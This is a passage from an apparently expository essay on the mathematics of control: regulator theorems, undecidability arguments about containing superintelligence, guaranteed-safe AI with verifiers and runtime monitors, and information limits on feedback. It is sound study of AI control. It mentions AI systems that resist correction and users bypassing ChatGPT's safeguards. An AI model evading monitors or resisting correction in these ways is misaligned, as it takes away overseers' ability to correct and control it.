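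### Models in the eye of the observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, try to accommodate both sides. They prove that an observer can always interpret a regulator's internal state as a belief about its surroundings, provided that some set of joint states of the regulator and its surroundings satisfies the goal and the two never leave that set once they are in it. The regulator doesn't have to be optimal or simple.

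Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and the office never drifts more than a degree past either point. An observer could treat "on" as the belief that the office is between 18 and 21 °C, and "off" as the belief that it is between 19 and 22 °C. When a new reading changes the thermostat's state, the attributed belief changes as it might for a careful reasoner who may also forget things. The proof covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, including those where the regulator cannot observe everything around it or where the goal concerns the regulator's own condition, such as an animal's body temperature.

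The belief may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, that the door is where it should be. A detective eliminating suspects has beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues place many simple robots and organisms between these extremes, and the governor belongs there too, because the angle of its arms narrows down what the engine's speed could be. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that designers must start by building a model. They also insist that the model belongs partly to the observer, who chooses what counts as the regulator and what its goal is.

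Ruffini proposes a definition that needs no such choices about beliefs. He measures the complexity of a record by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let Δ be the number of bits by which a regulator reduces the complexity of the system's output, compared with leaving the regulator off. The regulator contains a model to the extent that knowing it shortens the description of the system, and M is the number of bits saved. Before seeing any output, Ruffini gives each program a probability that halves with every extra bit of length. He then proves that the probability of any particular pair of system and regulator, given the output, is at most

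C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this limit. The theorem assumes that everything is deterministic, but it needs no linear equations and no perfect control.

This is a reason to suspect that a successful regulator shares information with its system, but it doesn't prove that any given regulator does. Someone who cuts the power to a complicated machine makes its output extremely simple while knowing almost nothing about the machine. The formula makes such a pair of regulator and system improbable in advance, but still possible. Ruffini also concludes that all the pairs with little shared information are improbable taken together, but a limit on each pair's probability doesn't establish this by itself, because there are so many pairs.

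### Regulators that have to generalise

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a large set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer its performance is to the best possible, the more accurate the model must be.

The two departments show why. If the coupling is c, the best controller of the sum subtracts (0.5 + c)/2 of it from each department, which brings the sum to zero in one step. That fraction is 0.55 for a coupling of 0.6 and 0.75 for a coupling of 1.0. An observer could calculate the coupling from this controller's responses, so the controller must have that information in some form. The controller that always subtracts 0.3 of the sum responds the same way whatever the coupling is, and it still keeps the departments stable in both cases. But at a coupling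 of 1.0, it removes only a tenth of the sum at each step, while the best controller removes all of it.

The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's choices do not affect the variables it has to predict, which excludes most control problems. Richens and colleagues dropped this assumption in a 2025 theorem about agents that can fully observe their surroundings and reliably achieve many different goals, each with several steps. Their proof extracts a model from the agent's choices. For example, a robot about to try a door 100 times might choose between the goal that the door sticks at most 30 times and the goal that it sticks more than 30 times. A competent robot will pursue the more likely goal. Changing the number 30 and observing where the robot's choice switches gives an estimate of how often the door sticks. The estimates improve as the goals involve more steps and the robot fails less often.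 The proof does not yield a model for an agent that pursues only immediate goals.

### What a missing model costs

None of these theorems implies that control fails without a complete model. Each shows that a regulator that achieves some kind of success has, or probably has, a model of some kind. At most, this implies that a regulator without the model falls short of that kind of success. The controller that subtracts 0.3 of the sum shows how much the requirements differ.

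| Result | Success it assumes | What counts as the model | The controller that subtracts 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Lowest possible entropy, with no needless randomness | A fixed response to each state | Has one, although its control is not optimal |
| Wentworth | Best decisions on many possible tasks, with the least memory | Probabilities of the system's states | Stores none |
| Internal model principle | Exact cancellation of a class of disturbances | A generator of those disturbances | Has none, so a constant push of 1 leaves the sum at 2 |
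| Virgo and colleagues | Staying within the goal from some starting points | A state that an observer can treat as a belief | Has a thin one, its latest reading of the sum |
| Ruffini | Output much simpler than without the regulator | Information shared with the system | May have a little, in the choice of 0.3 |
| Richens and colleagues | Near-best results under many changes or goals | An approximate causal or predictive model | Has none, and does not achieve near-best results |

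Wentworth's theorem and those of Richens and his colleagues offer Ellen the most support. The controller of self-sustaining machinery would face changing conditions and many kinds of task, so it could not do well with a single fixed number. It would need a rich model, and the theorems give good reason to think this model would have to become richer as the tasks became more varied. Yet Wentworth's regulator makes the best decisions available while remaining uncertain about the state, and Richens and Everitt's agent can do nearly as well as possible with an approximate model. Both lose some performance because of what they don't know. Whether people could survive that loss depends on how large it gets before the controller can correct it, and the theorems give no upper limit for it.

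## What undecidability rules out for someone designing a system

Ideally, engineers would prove that a controller's program will never do harm before they switch it on. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no method can settle questions of this kind for every program. Some writers have concluded from this that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently advanced AI. Whether that follows depends largely on whether the designer has to deal with every program or can choose one.

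### Programs that never finish

The halting problem is to determine, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Anyone could then write a program C that takes the text of a program and runs H to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. C runs forever if H outputs "finishes", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When C is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it. H is wrong about C, so no such H exists.

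A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program answers it correctly in every case. C resembles the relay that contradicted the displayed forecast, except that nobody can hide H's answer from C, because C contains a copy of H. Some other program could still be right about C. For any single program and input, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, but it is hard to know which.

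In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to properties of what programs do, meaning the output they give for each input. Rice's theorem says that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it. One such property is whether a program ever prints the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under a thousand lines long, which anyone can check by counting.

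Turing's result also connects programs with Gödel's first theorem, that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and axioms a computer can recognise is incomplete. Suppose such a system proved only true statements and could settle, for every program and input, whether the program finishes. A computer could then solve the halting problem by searching through all possible proofs until it found the relevant one. So for any such system that proves only true statements, there is a program that runs for ever but the system cannot prove that it does. Arguments about control need this link between Gödel's theorem and machines, but it guarantees only that some such program exists, which may not be one a designer would use.

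### From harm to halting

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a program that checks whether an AI will harm people. Suppose a program called Harm could always determine correctly whether running any given program on a given input would harm anyone. The input might describe the whole state of the world. A second program, Control, would use Harm to block the dangerous programs and run the rest.

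For any program T and input I, we can write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world so that T itself cannot hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that hurts people, such as opening a valve that releases a factory's solvent into the groundwater. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T finishes, so running Harm on HaltHarm would reveal whether T finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist, and neither can Control.

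Suppose T is a program that goes through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. People have looked for such a number since 1742 without finding one. HaltHarm will open the valve only if T finds one, so a perfect checker would have to determine whether such a number exists. An engineer could avoid this problem by not giving HaltHarm access to the valve.

Applying this theorem to a particular AI requires further assumptions. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They also set a demanding standard for containment, since Control must block a program if and only if it would do harm. They state Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering every property that some programs have and others lack, but this does not affect their argument because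 safety depends on what a program does.

Haider relies on the same proof for one of the five constraints on complete control and adds no new theorem. Two of the other constraints, the difficulty of codifying human values and the tendency of some AI systems to resist correction, are not about computability. Haider then recommends imperfect safeguards that engineers would have recommended anyway, including formal verification, monitoring and human oversight.

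*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026) makes the more sweeping claim that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But a machine that can run any program still has many predictable features. For example, it cannot open a valve that isn't connected to it, and an engineer can confirm this by tracing the wires.

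In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into five categories: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. The theorem about Harm fits best under deduction. They conclude that deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is true of a guarantee that has to cover every program. They also found that some theorems have implicit assumptions that limit their use. The relevant assumption here is that the checker must accept whatever program it receives.

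### Choosing the program

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this objection within two months of the paper's publication. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, anyone can predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER also suggested that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. This is harder now that some AI agents write and run their own code, though engineers can limit how long that code runs and keep it from accessing anything dangerous.

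A designer can also use a checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof of safety within, say, an hour, and otherwise answers "unknown", which counts as a refusal. No theorem forbids this, because the checker does not have to recognise every harmless program. Like a conservative model, it errs on the safe side. It must reject infinitely many harmless programs, because if it rejected only finitely many, a list of those exceptions would make it perfect, which undecidability rules out. The rejected programs might all be ones that nobody wants, or they might include every useful program, which would make the checker useless. The theorems don't determine where between these extremes a real checker would fall.

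Restricted programming languages make proofs about programs easier to find. If a language requires the number of repetitions of every loop to be fixed before the loop starts, every program in it finishes. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers verify restricted programs for safety-critical jobs such as train scheduling. They think the restrictions would be useless for a superintelligence that has to deal with epidemics, poverty and climate change, but they do not show that any of these problems needs an unrestricted language.

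They have a better argument, based on a contest called the busy beaver. The goal is to find which simple machine with n internal states writes the most symbols, among those that start with a blank tape and eventually stop. Each n has an answer, but no single program finds it for every n, so the methods have to become more complicated without limit as n grows. When they wrote, there were still about 40 five-state machines that people believed would never stop but could not yet prove it for. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases in 2024. If five-state machines were this hard to analyze, an AI with billions of parts could be far harder.

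Engineers who write a program line by line can avoid this problem by writing one they understand. But developers train large neural networks instead of writing them, and know little about how the resulting programs work. Such a program may be nearly as hard to check as an arbitrary one. CSER acknowledged that complicated programs can have unintended consequences even when nothing about them is undecidable in principle.

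### Building systems that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can check whether an arbitrary AI always meets a given standard. They propose building AI systems from parts already proved to meet the standard, combined only in ways that ensure the whole system meets it too. They also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps.

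The most common neural networks always halt after producing an output, because they perform a fixed amount of arithmetic for each one. A tester could in principle try all 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits. For 20 bits that is about a million runs, but for a message of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, the number of runs has over 2,400 digits. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A judge function checks each output as the network produces it, and the system replaces any output that fails with a harmless default, so the result always meets the judge's standard without anyone having to test every input.

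Loops can undo the guarantee that a program will stop. A language model might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so the software running it cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent runs the model repeatedly, and this outer loop needs its own limit.

Melo and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing that a system halts also makes its alignment decidable. This holds when inputs have a fixed maximum size, as in their example, but not in general. For any program T, one can write a new program that receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and opens the solvent valve if T has finished by then. The new program always stops, but it is harmless for every n only if T never finishes, so no checker can decide in every case whether such a program is harmless.

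A question can be decidable and still have an answer the designer does not want. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that halts is not necessarily aligned, and a designer could use the same filter with a bad judge to build a reliably misaligned system. They also assume that somebody has already written the judge function, which is the hard part. Halting does not undo harm a program has already caused. If a program opens a solvent valve, the solvent keeps spreading after the program stops. Some controllers, such as one that heats an office in January, must not stop at all.

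Another reply to the undecidability theorems is that real computers have finite memory. A machine with M bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ᴹ states. If it is still running after 2ᴹ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop, so an observer can find out whether it halts by waiting that long. At a billion steps a second, the wait is at most 18 minutes for 40 bits and 38 million years for 80 bits. (Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, which seems optimistic without a very large number of computers.) Finite memory therefore makes the check possible in principle, but in practice it takes too long unless the program has some structure that allows a shortcut.

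### Sound, complete and tractable

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that verification remains limited even for systems with finite memory. According to his trilemma, no method of verifying general AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound method never approves an unsafe system, a complete method approves every safe one, and a tractable method needs time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

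For a single finite system, the proof uses safety requirements so complicated that checking them is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with moderate memory and unlimited time. The trilemma assumes that no tractable method solves all such problems, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that this assumption rules out every method faster than exponential, but it rules out only tractable ones.

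Undecidability returns when the guarantee must cover all finite systems, whatever their size. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita uses this theorem against Melo and colleagues, arguing that a check of one finite machine does not cover the larger machine it may turn itself into. That is a fair reply if the machine can keep growing, as Ellen's self-sufficient machinery could. If the designer can enforce a maximum size, only finitely many cases remain, and the difficulty is again the amount of computation needed to check them.

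The trilemma still allows a checker that gives up completeness by refusing some safe actions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this and describes what various safeguards give up. If a monitor works in a simple language, the AI can't take any action that the language can't describe. If the AI has to attach a proof of safety to each action, it can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. He treats these losses as evidence of a deep conflict between safety and generality, but engineers accept similar losses whenever they build in a safety margin.

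A theorem about testing covers any checker that looks only at a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs and approves the program if all of that behaviour is correct. For any such checker, some program behaves correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all the others. Even if the tests grow by one input each week, a program that also changes weekly can pass every test and still fail on the next input, forever. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone, but the theorem does not apply to a checker that reads the program's text.

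### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita then asks whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it has rewritten itself. He represents rewriting as a fixed rule that turns any program into its successor, and assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, not on its text. He also assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never gives any output is unsafe and has an unsafe successor. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that no program can decide in every case whether a program and its successor have the same safety status.

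He concludes that even when we know a program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be. This does not follow, as his own example shows. There, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule that produces its successor deletes every answer except the one for input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe can predict that the next one will not be. No algorithm can determine in general whether the current program is safe, but he assumes we already know that it is.

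The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it correctly answers a question about frost, and each rewrite makes it work through a question about floods before it answers anything else. If the program would calculate for ever on the flood question, its successor will never answer the frost question. A checker would have to solve the halting problem to predict this for every program that is safe today.

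Gumbau Mezquita goes too far when he generalises this to say that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Suppose a heating program rewrites itself every week, but a separate switch that it cannot alter cuts power to the heating when the office reaches 25 °C. The program's behaviour could keep changing for ever, and the heating would never warm the office past that limit, except with the heat left in the radiators. He grants that his theorem may not apply to a system that can make only a small set of permitted changes, but counts the system's lost ability to improve itself as a drawback. How serious that drawback is depends on which improvements the designer has to forbid.

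### Proofs about a model of the world

A proof that a program never opens a valve covers only the program. Whether anyone is harmed also depends on what is behind the valve and where it would go. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods that try to account for such conditions outside the program. The paper starts from the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

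A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three parts besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of code written by people can check one. Gumbau Mezquita further argues that any AI capable of supervising another would need its own supervisor, but this argument assumes that all the supervisors modify themselves, which a proof checker does not have to do.

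One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order and must refuse any sequence that could help produce a pathogen. Programmers could probably verify that it refuses every sequence on a list. But identifying dangerous sequences that aren't on the list requires knowledge of biology, which a proof about the machine can't provide. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells.

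The model needs only enough detail for the specification, not a complete record of the world. It can allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting what any one person will do. But it should cover all the AI's potential future effects relevant to the specification, and overestimate them where possible. Ellen would deny that anyone can do this for self-sufficient machinery.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complicated or chaotic for a sufficiently accurate model, even in principle. One of their answers is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves that the AI is safe for n steps if the model is right. The probability that the AI is safe in reality is then at least

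(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the proof guarantees safety with a probability of 99.9% over a thousand steps, but only 37% over a million. A controller that acts once a second takes a million steps in under 12 days. To guarantee 99% over 500 years, ε would have to be about one in 1.6 trillion. The true probability of safety may be much higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm, but the proof would not show that. The proof also does not establish ε, which has to come from testing or judgement.

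They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be too. This is less convincing, because a plan may depend on far fewer facts than are needed to account for everything that could go wrong. An arsonist, for example, needs to know much less about a building than the people who have to make it fireproof. Besides, Ellen's main worry is unplanned side effects.

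Their remaining answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That seems right. A regulator can challenge assumptions that are written down, which is a reason to prefer this approach to less explicit ones, but the assumptions may still be false.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system as it runs, in case the model is wrong, and handing over to a trusted backup when the world stops matching the predictions. A self-driving car can't simply switch off its controller on a motorway, so the backup has to bring it safely to a stop. They also suggest letting a system operate only for a limited period before someone has to verify it again.

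Such a monitor would have exposed the growing gap between the two departments when the coupling was −0.6 instead of 0.6. The gap was hidden because the sum of their deviations was shrinking. The model predicts that a sum of 1 will become 0.5 at the next step, but it becomes −0.7. A monitor that compared the predicted and actual sums would raise the alarm after one step, unless the sum started at zero. The gap grows slowly enough to leave plenty of time to act, but if it grew tenfold per step, even an immediate alarm might come too late.

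## How fast errors grow and how fast they can be corrected

Ellen gives no unit for comparing the control that self-sufficient machinery would need with the control that is possible. But for simple systems, control theorists measure in bits how much a controller has to learn about the system at each step, and they can prove how much is enough.

### Bits per step

The two departments' backlogs make work for each other. Without control, the sum of the backlogs grows by 10% at each step, while the difference between them shrinks towards zero. Suppose a controller knows only that the sum lies somewhere in a range one unit wide. After seven steps, the range is 1.95 units wide. The answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the sum is in the upper half, cuts the range to 0.97 units, and the controller can then adjust the sum so that the range is centred on zero again. One bit every seven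 steps is therefore enough to keep up with the growth. The exact minimum rate is log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits per step.

This is a case of the data-rate theorem, which several groups proved under different assumptions. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) gives the standard condition for a linear system as

R > sum of log₂|λ| over every λ larger than 1 in size

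where R is the number of bits per step that reach the controller, and each λ is the growth factor of one independent pattern of movement, such as the sum. Patterns that shrink add nothing. A million parts that settle by themselves therefore need no information at all, while a single part that doubles at each step needs more than one bit per step. A thousand separate pairs of departments would need 138.

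In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved that if a controller receives one of M possible messages at each step, the smallest M that works for a growth factor a is the whole-number part of a, plus one. Two messages are therefore enough for any growth factor from 1 up to, but not including, 2. For example, if no disturbance to the departments' sum exceeds 1, the controller needs to know only whether the sum is positive or negative. If the sum starts within 2.22 of zero and the controller pushes it back by 1.22 at every step, the sum never leaves that range.

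A controller with exact readings could hold the sum within 1. The difference between the two controllers widens as growth speeds up. With a growth factor of 1.9, the controller that knows only the sign can at best guarantee that the sum stays within 20, while one with exact readings can still hold it within 1. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) makes the same distinction in general: noise affects the rate needed for a given standard of performance, but not the minimum rate needed for stability.

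Real disturbances may have no upper limit. Kostina and colleagues handle this by having the sensor check on a schedule whether the deviation is still in the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the deviation. This keeps the deviation's long-run average size finite, but a rare shock can still push it past any particular limit. If a single shock can be that large, no amount of information can prevent this, which matters a great deal when the limit is a lethal concentration of a substance.

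*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that the theorem's formula also gives the rate needed to hold a nonlinear system near a chosen point, using the growth factors at that point. Bringing the system back from far away is a different problem. *Action-Directed Information* adds that enough bits do not guarantee the right result, because a machine can remain quite predictable while following the wrong path after a fault.

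The formula has no term for the number of components or pairs of components. To show that control is impossible in this sense, Ellen would therefore have to show that harmful patterns grow so fast, or in such numbers, that controlling them all would require more bits than any controller can collect.

### What a bit can buy

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that does not assume linear equations. They measure disorder by entropy, as Ashby did, and compare a controller that observes the system before acting with one that acts blind:

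entropy removed with feedback ≤ most entropy removable blind + information about the state

A coin in a closed box is equally likely to be heads or tails, and a machine can either turn it over or leave it. If the machine cannot sense the coin, neither action makes heads more likely. With a perfect sensor, it can turn over every tail, which removes the coin's one bit of entropy. A sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies only 0.53 bits of information about the coin. If the machine acts on that sensor's readings, the coin ends up tails one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, the minimum the limit allows.

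Some actions reduce disorder without any information. Tilting a tray sends every marble on it into one corner, wherever the marbles were, and an operator can shut all the valves in a factory without knowing which were open. These blind actions have the same role as the tortoise's shell in Ashby's law, so a designer short of information should look for them first. Touchette and Lloyd also note that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient.

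*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) points out that the limit covers a single action. Controlling a system that keeps producing new disorder takes new information each time, so the requirement is again a rate in bits per step. The article also mentions a related limit in living cells, where the number of signalling events restricts how steady a cell can keep its count of some molecule. Ioannis Lestas and colleagues worked out this limit in 2010 and found that halving the fluctuations takes at least 16 times as many signals.

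### Acting on old readings

Information also has to arrive in time. The controller of the two departments removes 0.6 of the sum it measures, which leaves half of the sum at the next step. If its readings are one step old, the rule becomes

next sum = 1.1 × present sum − 0.6 × previous sum

and with longer delays it subtracts 0.6 of a still older sum. The controller then keeps correcting after the deviation has gone, and overshoots.

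| Age of the reading | What the sum does |
|---|---|
| Current | Halves at each step |
| One step | Swings back and forth, shrinking by 23% per step |
| Two steps | Swings with a period of about 11 steps, growing by 0.4% per step |
| Three steps | Swings and grows by 8% per step |

With readings two steps old, the swings take about 160 steps to double, so a short trial might not reveal the problem.

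A controller that makes smaller corrections can tolerate the delay. If it subtracts 0.1 of the sum from each department instead of 0.3, the swings die out even when readings are two or three steps old. *Objections to PCT Answered*, from IAPCT, an association that promotes a theory of behaviour as control, makes this point against Ashby, whom it blames for the belief that feedback fails whenever there is a lag. The example supports this point, but smaller corrections also leave a larger error. A constant push of 1 leaves the sum at 10 instead of 2.

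A model also helps with delay, because a controller that knows the growth factor and remembers its recent actions can calculate the present sum from an old reading. Kostina and colleagues showed that a constant delay then does not increase the number of messages needed. But the controller cannot account for a disturbance that happened after the reading, so the disturbance grows uncorrected until a reading that reflects it arrives.

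Someone balancing a stick on a fingertip has the same problem. Suppose the stick has a weight at the top, and the person takes 0.3 seconds to see it lean and move their hand. During that time, the lean of a one-metre stick can grow by a factor of 2.6, and that of a ten-centimetre stick by a factor of about 20. These factors are also lower limits on fragility, because any linear controller of the stick must, at some frequency, amplify errors in its own readings by at least that much. Using a longer stick lowers this limit, which practice can't do.

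### Moving errors instead of removing them

Even without extra delay, feedback cannot reduce every kind of disturbance. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published the basic result in 1945. Suppose an outside load adds to the total backlog that the departments' controller measures, but does not create more work. A constant load of 1 leaves the total 0.2 away from normal, but a load that alternates between +1 and −1 makes it swing by 1.4, because each correction arrives just as the load reverses. In this loop, the controller reduces loads that take longer than about ten steps to complete a cycle and amplifies faster ones.

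Bode's integral adds up these effects across all frequencies. At each frequency, it uses the logarithm of the factor by which the loop changes a disturbance, which is negative for a reduction and positive for an amplification. In a linear loop where each action takes at least one step to have an effect, the average of these logarithms is zero if the system and controller are both stable on their own, so reducing disturbances at some frequencies means amplifying them at others. If the system is unstable, the average is positive. For the two departments it is log₂ 1.1, the same 0.14 bits as in the data-rate theorem.

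Stronger control cannot change this average. If the controller removes 1.1 times the sum instead of 0.6, a constant load leaves an error of only 0.1, but an alternating one now causes swings of 2.1. Engineers therefore put the amplification at frequencies where few disturbances occur. This works for gusts of wind, whose frequencies they can measure in advance, but less well against an opponent who can choose the frequency. Warning from outside the loop also helps. In Conant and Ashby's example, a cow's skin detects the cold before it reaches the blood.

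### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially even though the system as a whole stays within bounds. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, which biologists have used as a crude model of a population:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

With r = 4 and x between 0 and 1, a small error in x doubles at each step on average. An observer who knows x to one part in a million can forecast it to within 0.1 for about 17 steps, which is called the prediction horizon. Measuring x a thousand times more accurately adds only ten steps, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Ellen is right that such growth makes any long simulation useless.

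Yet a controller can hold the map steady by forecasting only one step ahead. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, but any small deviation roughly doubles and changes sign at each step. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 how to hold a chaotic system at such a point by making tiny adjustments to a parameter such as r. Suppose x has drifted to 0.751. With r left at 4, the next value would be 0.748. Raising r for one step by about a quarter of one percent, to 4.0107, brings x to within 0.00001 of 0.75. The controller then measures x again and makes a new correction.

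Touchette and Lloyd calculated that to hold x within a given interval when errors double at each step, the controller must measure x at least twice as finely as that interval, which takes at least one bit per step. If it corrected only every ten steps, a deviation would grow about a thousandfold between corrections, so each measurement would have to be about a thousand times finer than the interval. The theoretical minimum would still be an average of one bit per step, but in practice frequent rough corrections are usually easier to make than rare precise ones.

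The method also applies to systems more complex than one-line equations. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies a similar analysis to turbulent flow along a wall, where actuators at the wall oppose the motion of the fluid to reduce drag, without anyone forecasting the path of each eddy. Such control requires frequent measurements and a way to act on the system, and nobody can adjust the weather as they can adjust r.

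### Large networks

Chaos can make errors grow in a system of any size. Ellen also expects control to become harder as the number of parts grows. In 1970, Ashby and Mark Gardner ran computer simulations of randomly connected systems and found that stability depended on connectance, the share of possible connections that exist. The ecologist Robert May generalized this result in 1972. Thorne (2026) explains in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* that May gave every part the same tendency to return to its normal level and let randomly chosen parts push one another up or down with random strengths that average zero.

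With the self-damping of each part set to 1, a large network of this kind is almost always stable if

strength × √(parts × connectance) < 1

and almost always unstable if the left side is greater than 1. Strength here is the typical size of a coupling. The square root appears because random pushes partly cancel. A part with four times as many connections receives a combined push only about twice as large. With strength 0.3 and connectance 0.1, 100 parts give 0.95 and 200 give 1.34, so doubling the network makes it unstable although no individual part or connection has become any worse.

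An unstable network may still be controllable. *Glassy features and complex dynamics in ecological systems* (2022) uses a theorem to explain the instability criterion. The growth rates of such a network fill a circle whose radius is May's number, and the network is unstable when part of the circle crosses zero. The share of the circle beyond zero gives an estimate of how many patterns grow, and the data-rate formula converts their growth into bits. The table's unit of time is how long an isolated part takes to lose 63% of its deviation.

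| Parts | Average connections per part | May's number | Growing patterns | Bits needed per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 1.34 | about 15 | about 3 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1.34 | about 150 | about 30 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 4.24 | about 700 | about 1,400 |

Three bits per unit of time is very little for a network of 200 parts, though each pattern is spread over many parts and a practical controller might need many sensors to detect it. The last two rows matter more for Ellen's expectation that control falls behind. If every part keeps the same number of connections as the network grows, the information needed grows in proportion to the number of parts. If connectance stays the same, ten times as many parts need more than 400 times as many bits. His expectation is therefore correct for a random network whose connectance stays the same as it grows, and the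 engineers' habit of dividing systems into loosely connected sections is a remedy where they can enforce it.

Real networks aren't random, and May did not claim that they were. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) quotes his conclusion that ecologists should look for the "devious strategies which make for the stability in enduring natural systems". One such strategy is negative feedback, in which a change sets off effects that counteract it. More foxes mean fewer rabbits, and fewer rabbits then mean fewer foxes. If B in the two-part example lowered A by 0.6 of B's deviation instead of raising it, deviations would shrink by 22% per step without a controller. *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011) compares large networks with strength 0.5 and connectance 0.1. Random networks lose stability at 40 species, and predator-prey networks at 304.

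*Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) argues that May's reasoning is incomplete even for random systems, some of which become more stable as they grow or as their interactions strengthen. It also notes that rainforests, with many strongly interacting species, tend to be more stable than sparse arctic communities. Thorne takes an engineering approach, using tests that can certify that a particular structured network is stable.

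These objections mean there is no general law that large systems must be unstable, but they don't show that self-sufficient machinery would be safe. The ecosystems we see are a selected sample, because species that destabilised old ecosystems have mostly disappeared, or the ecosystems have. New machinery would not have gone through that selection. Even a stable population of machines could settle at a level that people could not survive.

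### How many parts to push

In an influential 2011 paper, Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási looked for the smallest number of separate inputs a controller needs to bring every part of a network to any chosen state. They found that this number depends mainly on how connections are distributed among the parts. Networks with unevenly distributed connections, including many real ones, need separate inputs to a large fraction of their parts.

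Cowan, Chastain and colleagues replied in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011) that this follows from an assumption about the parts. In the model, unless the data include a link from a part to itself, a part keeps its value forever when nothing acts on it. A part that drives two such parts always moves them in the same proportion, so it can't set them separately. But most real parts return to normal at their own rates, as when molecules break down or neurons go quiet. If two parts return at different rates, a single input can set them separately by timing its pushes. Cowan and colleagues proved that one input is enough to control almost any network of such parts.

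They call this conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks and say that the useful question is whether a system is almost uncontrollable. An example is a system with two unconnected parts that keep 50% and 51% of their deviations at each step and receive the same pushes. To move them from zero to +1 and −1 in two steps, the controller has to push by −200 and then by 101. A 1% error in the first push would leave both parts about one unit off target.

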